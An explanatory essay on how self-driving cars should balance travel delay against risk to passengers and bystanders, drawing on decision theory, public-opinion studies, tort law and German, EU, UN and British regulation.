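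Responsibility can sometimes be divided by task, though. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) follow the philosopher Sven Nyholm in asking who supervises the machine, and contrast two crashes from 2016. A Tesla hit a truck while its driver was supposed to be watching the road and ready to take over, so it could make sense to hold the driver accountable. A Google self-driving car hit a bus while, on their account, the company monitored the car's performance and the person inside had no way to supervise it, so Google was at least partly responsible. A robotaxi passenger can't supervise the car either, and so has a weak claim to decide how it treats risks to other people, while the company has a strong reason to judge the policy by its total effects.

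### Copying an attitude or offering a menu

Even if users should decide, their attitudes to risk are hard to measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare "proxy agents", which copy the user's attitude to risk, with "off-the-shelf tools", for which developers set one attitude or offer a choice of several. They build on a later paper in which Thoma distinguishes three views about making risky decisions for others: the decision-maker may use any reasonable attitude, must use one particular attitude, or must copy the attitude of the person affected.

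They model a menu on the choice of funds in a pension plan. In an example they take from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in a conservative portfolio in 1970 would have grown to about $390,000 by 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive portfolio would have reached about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. Savers can see what they would have gained and lost with each attitude to risk. A similar menu for cars would have to list harm to people outside the car as well as delay, since a passenger notices only the delay.

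Clatterbuck and colleagues favour fixed tools, partly because some users are reckless. They would not let a car copy a driver who goes 30 mph over the speed limit. Copying a cautious user can also be dangerous, depending on what the user is cautious about. They imagine a passenger who is very averse to being late, and whose car speeds to have the best chance of arriving on time.

In a standard test of risk attitudes by Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002), people make ten choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one, as the chance of the larger prize rises from 10% to 100%. A risk-neutral person takes the safer lottery four times and then switches to the riskier one. Across the versions of the test, 56% to 81% of people were risk-averse, 13% to 29% were risk-neutral and 6% to 15% were risk-seeking.

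Most people are cautious, but the tests are poor at measuring how cautious a particular person is. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people take fewer risks when they stand to win real money than when the choice is hypothetical. They are also more cautious when selling a lottery than when buying one. Even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with the test, so a car calibrated to one person's answers could reflect how the questions were asked rather than how cautious that person is.

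Simply asking people how willing they are to take risks works better. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, this gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude. Their answers about different parts of life, including driving, had correlations of about 0.5, so a cautious investor may still be a bold driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest sorting users into a few broad classes, matching each class with a ready-made profile, and then adjusting the profile for the task. OpenAI, which develops such agents, funded their work, and their recommendation leaves developers with much of the control. However, their evidence on measurement comes mostly from independent economists. It mainly concerns people's own money, so it gives little guidance on how users would want a car to choose between one death and two.

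When developers don't know a user's attitude to risk, the philosopher Lara Buchak would have them assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver would need the passengers' permission to drive them without seat belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle gives losses more weight than missed gains, and so already assumes a strong aversion to risk. The principle also fits Thoma's lane change poorly, because caution in the carpool makes everyone safer in exchange for a short delay, whereas the risk-averse choice of lane kills more people on average.

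### When every car makes the same mistake

Thoma assumes throughout that the repeated choices are independent. Clatterbuck and colleagues rely on the same assumption in their example of a bet that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one such bet but take 100. The average gain is $125 a bet (their paper says $250), and the chance of losing money over 100 bets is about 7%. But if a single coin toss settled all 100, there would be a 50% chance of losing $75,000. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention that automated systems are often correlated with one another, and cite the sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading.

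Outcomes can also be correlated across cars that run the same software. Suppose B causes harm only if the software contains a particular fault, which has a 10% probability and would affect every encounter. Over 10,000 encounters, B has a 90% chance of costing nothing and a 10% chance of costing 80,000 units. The average is still 8,000, so a risk-neutral planner still prefers B to A's certain 10,000. But the chance that B turns out worse than A has risen from almost nothing to 10%, and B's cost would then be eight times A's. The designer now faces a single gamble, as the user did, but a larger one. Anyone who accepts the user's caution in one rescue has the same reason to accept the designer's caution here.

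A weak connection between encounters is enough to matter. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of B's total is

2.4 × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

With 10,000 encounters and a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 2,400, ten times the figure for independent encounters and more than B's average advantage of 2,000. Adding encounters no longer helps much, because the advantage and the standard deviation now grow at nearly the same rate.

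Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a crash that shows what a shared weakness might look like. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian at night. The software detected something ahead 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept reclassifying it as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid false alarms. Any car with the same software would have had the same delay, although we can't infer from one crash how closely failures across a fleet are correlated.

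Errors in estimated probabilities are another shared cause. If a prediction model understates the danger beside the parked vans, every car using it makes the same mistake. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that their estimate is right and a 10% chance that the true probability of a death is ten times as high. The average probability is 1.9 times the original estimate, and the speed with the lowest expected cost falls from 30 to 26 km/h. Even a risk-neutral planner therefore slows the cars down to allow for a possible shared error.

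Whether or not the planner dislikes risk, the cost function should also include any extra damage that comes from harm happening all at once. If 80,000 units of harm in a short time would overwhelm hospitals or force the company to withdraw every car, the social cost of B failing is more than 80,000.

A company can often avoid the gamble by introducing a policy gradually. Suppose it tries B in 100 encounters and goes back to A if they turn out badly. The total is 10,700 units (800 + 9,900) if B has the fault and zero if it doesn't, which averages to 1,070. That is far below the cost of committing to either option, and the worst case is only 7% above A's cost. This works because the imagined fault appears immediately. A fault that killed one person in every hundred million passes would almost certainly not appear in such a trial.

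### Averaging the worst outcomes

Where a trial can't reveal the fault, engineers can build in caution by having the car minimise conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst few per cent of outcomes, instead of the average cost of all outcomes. To calculate it at 5%, they rank the possible outcomes by cost and average the worst 5% by probability. The smaller the percentage, the more cautious the car, and at 100% the measure is the expected cost.

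The table applies the 5% version to options A and B. The third row assumes that the total follows a bell curve.

| Situation | Cost of A | Average cost of B | Average of B's worst 5% | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One encounter | 1 | 0.8 | 8 | A |
| 10,000, independent | 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,500 | B |
| 10,000, correlation of 0.01 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 13,000 | A |
| 10,000, all alike | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 | A |

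The result depends on whether engineers apply the measure to each encounter or to the fleet's total. If they apply it to each encounter, the cars always choose A. When encounters are independent, this causes 25% more harm on average to protect against a bad total that was already unlikely. If engineers apply the measure to the fleet's total, the cars choose B when encounters are independent and A when a fault could link them. In the linked case, A still causes 2,000 more units of harm on average, but it rules out a loss of 80,000.

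For very rare harms, applying the measure to each pass works like putting a much higher price on safety, even though it looks like a setting for the car's attitude to risk. In the van case, deaths are so rare that they all fall within the worst 5% of passes. Averaging over that 5% multiplies their expected cost by 20, which is equivalent to raising the price of a death from $14 million to $280 million. The car would slow from 30 to about 16 km/h, at a cost of roughly $50 million in delay for each death prevented.

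Applied to the whole fleet, the measure responds to the shared error instead. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that the true probability of a death is ten times the estimate. Over enough passes for ordinary luck to even out, the worst 5% of totals all occur when the true probability is the higher one, so the cars would slow to 19 km/h. Compared with the risk-neutral speed of 26 km/h, this would add about 1.6 cents per pass to the average combined cost of delay and harm.

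Conditional value at risk also ignores everything outside the tail, so it can rank two policies equally even if one causes far more routine harm. Engineers can avoid this by minimising a weighted mix of the overall average and the tail average. When all 10,000 encounters turn out alike, a weight of only 3% on the tail switches the choice from B to A. Engineers also have the least data on the tail. If the fault had a 1% probability instead of 10%, B would cost only 800 on average and 16,000 in its worst 5%, and the same 3% weight would favour B by a wide margin.

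## What risks do the public accept?

A designer could ask the public how much extra weight to give the worst outcomes, what price to put on safety, and how much weight to give people outside the car. The answers are useful only if they stay roughly the same when researchers change the wording of a question or the role they ask people to imagine. Most studies have asked whom a car should endanger, and fewer have asked how much delay people would accept to reduce the danger. That trade-off between delay and danger determines the car's speed past the parked vans.

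### Approving of a car and buying one

The best-known surveys are the six in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which questioned about 1,900 Americans online. In most of the scenarios, a car had to kill either its own passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. The scores in the table are medians on scales that run up to 100.

| Survey | Participants | Result |
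|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Likelihood of buying, with a relative on board: 50 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
| 4 | 267 | A car that kills its passenger to save ten people scored 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
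| 5 | 376 | Average support for a law requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Likelihood of buying: 59 without such a law, 21 with it |

People can consistently want other people's cars to minimise deaths and their own to protect its passengers, so "the public's preference" could mean either the rule they would choose for everybody or the car they would choose for themselves. The planner's objective is closer to the rule for everybody. People's preferences for their own car may matter less for robotaxis, because passengers don't choose the software, although a nervous passenger could still use another company. Bonnefon and colleagues recruited from a website for small paid tasks, so their participants did not necessarily represent the country. They also warned that the gap in survey 6 reflected opinion on a very new subject and might not last.

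The Moral Machine, a website that showed people similar dilemmas, collected almost 40 million judgments from 233 countries. The doctoral thesis *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) reports that the strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and younger people over older ones. Visitors chose to take part and could do so as often as they liked.

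Both projects told people exactly who would die, but a car approaching the vans doesn't know whether a child is behind them. Some philosophers argue that people judge risks in a fundamentally different way from certain deaths. Some researchers who use such dilemmas accept part of this criticism. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* recommends studying more ordinary questions, such as how aggressively a car should drive in heavy traffic.

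### Putting probabilities into the dilemma

The thesis describes three online studies, with 1,011 Americans in total, in which Krügel and his colleague Matthias Uhl tested whether probabilities change people's answers. They began with a runaway trolley heading for five people, which could be diverted to kill one person instead, and 92% of participants would divert it. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% still would. The share fell gradually as that chance rose to 20%, 50% and then 80%. At 80%, either choice causes one death on average, and 49% chose to divert.

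The third study replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car that had to endanger either one road worker or a group of five. The single worker's risk was always 1%, while the group's ranged from 0.2% to 1%. The answers were almost the same as in the trolley study, so in these cases at least, people judged small risks in much the same way as near-certain deaths.

The even split is harder to interpret. When the five workers face a risk of 0.2%, expected deaths are equal and a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer either option. Someone with the caution that Thoma describes would endanger the single worker, to rule out five deaths at once. Someone who cares most about the worst-off individual would endanger the group, since each member faces only a 0.2% risk. People may have been indifferent, or these two views may have cancelled out, so a designer can't tell from the split which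 attitude to risk to give the car.

In four experiments reported in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) found that most people chose to save five pedestrians over the driver, but the choice depended on the perceived risk of injury.

### Dividing the risk in ordinary traffic

The study closest to everyday driving is Krügel and Uhl's *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), a journal article with the same title as the thesis. In 2021, Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany, representative by age, sex and region, to place a self-driving car in one of 99 positions, from left to right, between two other road users. A crash was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The overall probability of a crash was lowest in the middle and rose at an increasing rate towards either side.

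On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers. Each extra passenger in that vehicle shifted an empty self-driving car by about 2.2 positions. When participants imagined themselves inside the car, the shift was 1.6 positions, but the difference could be due to chance.

A planner would also move away from the fuller vehicle. Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger is travelling between a car with five people on its left and a car with one person on its right. A crash on the left kills six people and one on the right kills two. If the probability of each crash falls exponentially with distance, the planner moves the car right until expected deaths are equal on both sides. Compared with staying in the middle, this raises the passenger's risk by 15% and cuts total expected deaths by 13%. An empty car would move further right, because its crashes would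 kill five or one instead of six or two, so a smaller shift with a passenger is not evidence of selfishness.

Participants seemed to understand the danger. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% correctly said that the middle position gave the self-driving car the lowest risk of a crash. So people who moved away from the middle were probably accepting a little more risk themselves to protect others.

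Krügel and Uhl suggest that the conflict Bonnefon and colleagues found may be weaker when risks are small. That may be true, but they asked participants where the car should drive, not which car they would buy. In the 2015 surveys, people usually approved of sacrificing themselves when asked what was moral, but became more protective when asked what they would buy. Krügel and Uhl propose repeating their test with participants who lose money when their imaginary car crashes. It would also help to let participants choose between a car that stays in the middle and one that moves over.

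The experiment gives only weak support for favouring cyclists. With one person on each side, participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Every crash in the experiment was fatal to everyone involved, so the results don't show how much extra room people would give cyclists to account for the worse injuries they would suffer in a real crash. The experiment also left out travel time, so it provides evidence about the weight on others but not about how much delay people would accept for a safer journey.

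### Braking or swerving when the odds are unclear

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports a preference that conflicts more clearly with minimising expected harm. In the first of two experiments, 872 people considered a case in which a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake in its lane, with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of hitting her, or swerve and brake, which might hit a bystander on the pavement. Some participants learned that the bystander's risk of being hit was 50%, and others that the car could not estimate it.

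More than 85% of participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and risk hitting a pedestrian rather than swerve and risk hitting a bystander, according to *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis. About 70% preferred this when the risk to the bystander was unknown. People considered staying more acceptable even when both risks were 50%. Meder and colleagues conclude that people see braking in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it doesn't minimise expected loss. For example, if the risk were 80% for the pedestrian and 50% for the bystander, 100 cars that stayed in lane would hit 30 more people on average than 100 that swerved.

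People may still care just as much about the additional victims. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response in such an emergency, given the tyres' grip and the car's limited information. Participants may have doubted that a real car could know the odds in the question. If so, they were applying a sensible rule for real roads, and a planner with the same doubts might choose it too.

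The second experiment, with 766 people, tested whether knowing the outcome changed people's judgments. If the car had stayed in its lane, the outcome made no difference to what people thought it should have done. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when it hit nobody, compared with less than 20% when it hit somebody, even though the car had made the same decision with the same information. A company that surveys people just after a crash could therefore get a different answer than it would have before the crash.

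### How much safer than a human driver?

Some studies measure how safe self-driving cars would have to be before people accepted them. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk from either self-driving or human-driven vehicles. To be as acceptable as human-driven vehicles, self-driving ones had to be four to five times as safe. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

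A fourfold requirement would be expensive if a car could meet it only by slowing down. In the van case, the probability of a death rises with the fourth power of speed, so cutting it to a quarter means driving at 21 km/h instead of 30. The extra delay would cost about $31 million for each death prevented, more than twice the official American price. A car that also sees better and reacts faster than a human driver could meet the requirement with less delay.

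Bonnefon and his two co-authors returned to the subject in 2021 and also found that people demand a very high level of safety. They attributed this partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average. A car that crashes 20% less often than the average driver can seem dangerous to someone who believes they crash half as often. A driver who really is that good would be right, since riding in the car would increase their own risk. But most drivers can't be better than the typical driver, so many must be mistaken.

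General opinion polls are less useful for measuring acceptable risk. In February 2025 AAA, the American motoring organisation, reported that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving car to carry them, while about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Someone who is afraid might want the cars to drive more slowly or to be kept off the road. Several critics cited in Krügel's thesis expect opinions to change as people gain experience of the cars. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions in cities with and without robotaxis, ideally before and after a service starts.

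### Payments, driving and discussion

Researchers can also infer preferences from what people pay or how they drive, or bring people together to discuss the choices. Official prices for a death are based on payments, but these concern people's own risk, so researchers can learn little from them about how much people care about risks to strangers.

In another study in Krügel's thesis, 1,138 American participants strongly preferred cars that could detect a crash and respond by stopping, calling the police and recording what had happened. They said they would pay for this technology, even though the crashes in the scenarios were fatal whatever the car did afterwards. People may value accountability in itself, which a count of injuries leaves out. If so, a planner should include it among the benefits.

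The way people drive is evidence of the risks they accept, because their choices have real consequences. *Automated Driving Safety* notes that even safe drivers take some risk when passing places where a pedestrian might be hidden, because they balance that risk against the speed of the traffic. It proposes deriving an acceptable level of risk from accident statistics and using it to set how the car drives near pedestrians. This makes the trade-off explicit, but a society can have a certain number of accidents without having agreed to them. A driver's speed also reflects the driver's own choices and beliefs, and a hidden pedestrian has no influence on it.

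People may also act differently at the wheel from how they recommend acting. A technology review, *Autonomous Vehicles Enabled by the Integration of IoT, Edge Intelligence, 5G*, cites a study in which people programming a car were more willing to endanger its occupants than people driving a simulator were. The format of the questions may matter less, since *How does the method change what we measure?* found broadly comparable results in virtual reality and written surveys. However, it also reports that dilemma studies have not systematically varied the severity of the crash.

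The best example of public discussion is Ethical Roads, a British project that Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) describe in *Self-driving but guided by people*. The project analysed 1,502 responses to an online survey about a self-driving bus, in which people rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 10. Most respondents came through Facebook, so they may not represent the British public. The project also held two three-hour workshops with 15 people in total.

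| Statement about the bus | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| It may take more risks to catch up after a traffic jam | 3.4 |
| In an unavoidable collision, it should protect its passengers first | 5.2 |
| It should take emergency action for a pedestrian, even at some risk to passengers | 7.0 |
| It should not break road rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.7 |
| It should break road rules to avoid a collision | 7.3 |

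The statement about holding up traffic used the example of crossing double white lines to pass a cyclist at 14 mph. Respondents were stricter about this than the specialists Suryana and colleagues interviewed about a similar case. But most respondents would cross the same lines to avoid hitting somebody, so they were not strict about rules in general.

Workshop participants also opposed taking risks to keep to a timetable, which Reed and colleagues call an "ethical red line". Taken literally, this would keep the bus at a crawl wherever speed added any danger. But some wanted the bus to edge out at a busy junction to avoid getting stuck. One recalled a human driver doing so and said, "The bus must take some risks." Most plausibly, they accepted the risks of ordinary careful driving and objected to anything beyond that. If so, their answer depends on what they consider ordinary, and doesn't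 show how much they would give up for safety.

Survey respondents and workshop participants also differed on whether the bus should break the law to make way for an ambulance. Survey respondents tended to favour letting it do so, while most people in the workshop that discussed this wanted it to obey. Discussion may have changed the workshop participants' minds, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Reed and colleagues also found that participants often understood the scenarios differently.

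In the first workshop, participants scored how much self-driving services would benefit them and their community. The average was 5.9 out of 10 at both the start and the end, although five of the eight people changed their score. Participants expected the buses to be at least as safe as today's services, but none could name an acceptable number of deaths and injuries. One doubted that they would accept the buses if more children died.

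Reed and colleagues had hoped to describe the public's values mathematically, but concluded that people disagreed too much on many topics. They suggest showing people simulations instead. If one person thinks it safe for a vehicle to pull out into a gap, the next person sees a smaller gap. Researchers could use the same method to measure how residents trade delay against injuries, which the other studies mostly leave out. They could show residents a car passing parked vans at different speeds, with the delay and expected injuries at each speed.

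### When people misjudge the danger

Suppose residents want cars to pass the vans at 19 km/h because they think a death is ten times as likely as it really is. If they value time and safety as the planner does, they would choose 30 km/h once they knew the true probability. A planner who followed their first answer would impose a delay that informed residents would not think worthwhile. Conversely, a driver who passes at 40 km/h because he overestimates how quickly he can brake may prefer a slower speed once he knows his real stopping distance.

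This is a good argument for correcting factual beliefs, as long as the correction is reliable. But estimates of rare deaths depend heavily on the model, and a company that wants shorter trips benefits when its model predicts little danger. Residents who see near misses every week may also know something about their street that the model leaves out. An independent body should check the estimate before anyone uses it to overrule residents.

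People can depart from the planner's choice without misjudging probabilities. Krügel and Uhl's participants knew that the middle position was the safest for them, and many moved anyway. Some people want to protect those who gain nothing from the trip, and recalculating the odds would not address that concern. Researchers can separate beliefs from values to some extent by giving people the best available estimate and asking again. If the answer changes, the first answer probably rested on a mistaken belief. If it doesn't, people may care about something other than the total harm, or they may not trust the estimate.

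Even well-informed preferences may be a poor guide to how a car should treat people. For example, a majority could prefer to put a disliked minority at greater risk. Critics cited in Krügel's thesis also argue that surveys collect people's choices without testing their reasons. Krügel replies that citizens should have a say in how traffic risks are distributed because they take part in traffic. Krügel and Uhl add that people answer a survey before they are in danger, when it is easier to judge by principle than by self-interest, and that a self-driving car can then hold to that judgment. They suggest training cars on the results of a popular vote. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* instead recommends combining principles the public shares with principles that have an independent ethical justification.

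A combination of this kind could exclude discriminatory preferences and still let the public influence the price of safety. People would not have to agree closely on that price, since halving or doubling it changes the best speed past the vans by no more than about 15%. The public's answers would be less useful for deciding how risk-averse the car should be, because they split evenly over the road workers and so don't show whether people are cautious or neutral about risk.

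## What does the law require when safety and progress conflict?

Judges and legislators decided how much delay drivers must accept for other people's safety long before anyone surveyed the public about self-driving cars. Some of their decisions come close to the social planner's objective, and one American judge wrote his as a formula.

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the owner should have kept him on board. He compared the burden of that precaution, B, with the probability of an accident without it, P, multiplied by the loss an accident would cause, L. Under this test, now called the Hand formula, a person who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

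Suppose a human driver passes the parked vans at 40 km/h and hits a pedestrian. With the prices and probabilities of the van case, slowing to 30 km/h would have cost 1.7 cents of time and prevented 3.6 cents of expected harm, so the driver was negligent under the formula. A driver already doing 30 km/h would not have been negligent, because slowing to 25 km/h would have cost 1.3 cents and prevented only 0.9 cents of expected harm. The formula gives the same speed as the planner because both compare the cost of slowing down with the harm it prevents.

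The answer can depend on which precaution the court considers. A pedestrian who argued only that the driver should have slowed from 40 to 20 km/h would lose her case, because slowing that much would cost slightly more than it saved, but she would win if she argued for 30. Talley avoids this problem by applying the test to each further precaution. He contrasts negligence with recklessness, which covers only the failure to take precautions whose benefits far exceed their costs. A driver doing 50 would probably be reckless in this sense, since slowing to 40 would have cost 1 cent and prevented 7.7 cents of harm.

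### Reasonable care in the courtroom

Hand doubted that courts could put numbers into his formula. In a 1949 case he wrote that the burden of taking care was the only one of the three quantities anyone could estimate, and often not even that. A robotaxi company has much better records than a barge owner, but P, the probability of harm, is still hard to estimate for something as rare as a death.

Jurors rarely see the formula. Under standard instructions in most American states, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. They may weigh costs against risks, but they may also rely on custom, on what they would do themselves, or on a sense that some risks are unacceptable.

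English judges have disagreed about how much the burden of a precaution should matter. In *Daborn v Bath Tramways* (1946), Lord Justice Asquith said that limiting every train to 5 mph would prevent accidents but slow national life intolerably. He was excusing the driver of a wartime ambulance with poor visibility, and a planner would also value an ambulance's time highly. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a woman was hit by a ball from a cricket ground. Balls had left the ground about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club was not liable because the risk was so small. But Lord Reid said that if the risk had been substantial, the difficulty of preventing it would have been no excuse.

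Lord Reid's approach gives odd results for a fleet. The risk from one driver passing the vans is surely small enough to ignore. But if a court called the whole fleet's risk substantial, the company could not defend itself by pointing to the cost of slowing down. The Hand formula gives the same answer for one pass as for a billion, because the cost of slowing down and the expected harm grow in proportion.

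Courts also depart from the formula when a driver breaks a traffic law. In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself, unless the driver has an accepted excuse. A driver who speeds on an empty road usually can't avoid a finding of negligence by showing that the time saved was worth more than the danger.

A victim's own carelessness can also reduce or eliminate the damages she collects. Suppose a pedestrian suffers $100,000 of harm and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to her and 40% to the driver. By Talley's classification of state laws, she would collect $40,000 in California or New York and nothing in Texas or Illinois, where a victim who bears most of the fault gets no compensation. In Virginia or Maryland, even a small share of the fault could leave her with nothing. The social cost of her injury is $100,000 in every state, so software that counted only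 the damages its owner expected to pay would value the same injury differently from state to state.

### Judging the design instead of the driver

Talley argues that it makes little sense to ask whether software took due care at the moment of a crash, because its designers made the relevant choices earlier. Courts would therefore have to examine the design under product liability law. An injured pedestrian can sue under that law even though she bought nothing from the manufacturer.

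Many American courts judge designs by a risk-utility test, which weighs the danger of a design against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of the law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it left the product not reasonably safe.

If a fleet passes vans a billion times at 35 km/h, the alternative might be a software update that lowers the speed to 30 km/h. The update would cost about $9.5 million in passengers' time and prevent $14.3 million of expected harm. The original design would fail the test and the updated one would pass, which matches the planner's choice.

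The same question applies to hardware. The Uber test car in the fatal 2018 crash had one lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Talley reports that Uber's earlier test cars had seven and that the change narrowed the car's vertical field of view. A court applying the risk-utility test would ask how much six more lidars would have cost and how many crashes they would have prevented.

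However, a trial is a poor way to find the policy with the lowest social cost. The court usually hears about one injury and one proposed alternative. The thousands of passengers whom that alternative would have delayed are not in court, and only the company has a reason to mention them. Some states also let a claimant win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In California, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) lets claimants use either this test or risk-utility. Under risk-utility, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

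### Germany and the EU on unavoidable harm

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, goes further than most laws in stating an objective for driving software. Section 1e requires a self-driving car's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm. When every option would harm some legally protected interest, the system must take account of the importance of each interest and give human life the highest priority. When every option would endanger someone's life, the system may not weight lives by personal characteristics.

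The planner's objective also includes avoiding and reducing harm, but it puts a high price on life rather than giving it strict priority. A car might have to either scrape a parked van, causing $3,000 of damage, or squeeze past with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing somebody. At $14 million per death, the expected harm from squeezing past is $1,400, so a planner would squeeze past, while a car that gave life absolute priority would scrape the van.

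The ban on using personal characteristics rules out valuing a child's death at twice an adult's, which the US consumer product safety agency briefly recommended for its own analyses. The wording leaves unclear whether a car may endanger one person to save five, because the number of people is not a personal characteristic. Germany's ethics commission had said in 2017 that designers must not offset victims against one another, but that programming to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable.

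None of this determines how fast a car should ordinarily drive, since delay is not a harm these provisions address. German traffic rules deal with delay separately. Road users must not harm or endanger anyone, and must not hinder or inconvenience anyone more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. Drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see, and must slow down enough around children to rule out any danger to them. They also may not obstruct traffic by driving slowly without good reason. German courts have generally applied the rule on children only where a driver sees a child or has a specific reason to expect one, although read literally it would require every car to crawl past parked vans.

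The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems similarly bans weighting lives by personal characteristics. It also bars a car from treating the lives of people outside it as less important than those of its occupants, so a planner's objective must give them at least equal weight. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, explains that the system must detect the risk of a collision in every reasonably foreseeable critical situation and carry out a suitable emergency manoeuvre.

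A footnote in the EU regulation also gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may justify a different measure. A car that spent all its time passing vans at 30 km/h would cause 3.6 deaths in 10 million hours. If it posed no danger the rest of the time, it could spend just over a quarter of its hours passing vans before reaching the limit. A fixed limit doesn't account for the cost of reducing the risk further, which a planner would want to know.

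### As safe as a careful and competent driver

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. The British government expected the prior-approval version to take effect in early 2027.

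*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a draft that requires manufacturers to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Under the draft, "the driving behaviour of the [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". When a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to reduce its severity. Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements.

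The second requirement matters because a ban on causing harm can backfire on its own. In *Crashing into the Unknown*, Gurney (2016) cites Noah Goodall's example of a car that is forbidden to injure anybody and so might not brake before a crash, because braking could give its passengers whiplash. Gurney expects society to want cars to minimise the harm from an unavoidable crash, whoever is at fault. The UN text is closer to this for collisions already under way than for the choice of speed beforehand. When applied to that choice, "cause" could mean either contributing to a crash or being to blame for it.

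The UN rules also take some account of progress. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, one paragraph of the draft concerns unreasonable disruption to traffic, and drafters proposed revised guidance on it in spring 2026. The drafters also disagreed about whose safety the rules should cover. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) reports that an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. Some delegates asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question until July.

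The general standard is that a self-driving car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers make this comparison in one or more ways, as long as they explain their approach. One company could compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, and another could simulate how such a driver would react to a child. The second method doesn't specify how fast the simulated driver was going when the child appeared. In Santa Monica, that speed could matter more than the driver's reaction time.

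Britain uses nearly the same standard. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The department published the draft in June in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation ran until 9 September, and a final version should go before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association.

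Under the draft's ten principles, cars should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards and adapt to the conditions. They should also seek to minimise risk to occupants and other road users, while avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". This limits the planner less than the European Commission's ethics report, which opposed any increase in risk to a group. No principle mentions delay or keeping traffic moving.

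Progress could still matter when self-driving cars are compared with human drivers. The British agencies that test drivers and approve vehicles have adapted the driving examiners' framework so they can use it to assess self-driving cars. Examiners penalise undue hesitation as well as excessive speed, so a car that waited too long at every junction might do badly. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing automated lane keeping with a higher standard of driver, one good enough to start training as an examiner.

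The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to provide meaningful statistics, and collision figures arrive too late to help ministers decide whether to authorise a car. The department also rejected a standard above "careful and competent", partly because a higher standard would delay self-driving cars and the safety benefits the department expects from them. A social planner would argue for a standard in the same way, but this standard doesn't require cars to minimise social cost.

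### Tests that fix a speed

Sidley explains that US federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, whereas the UN rules let each manufacturer make its own case. NHTSA, the US regulator, asked for comments on the UN draft in January 2026 in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, but adoption by the UN does not change American law.

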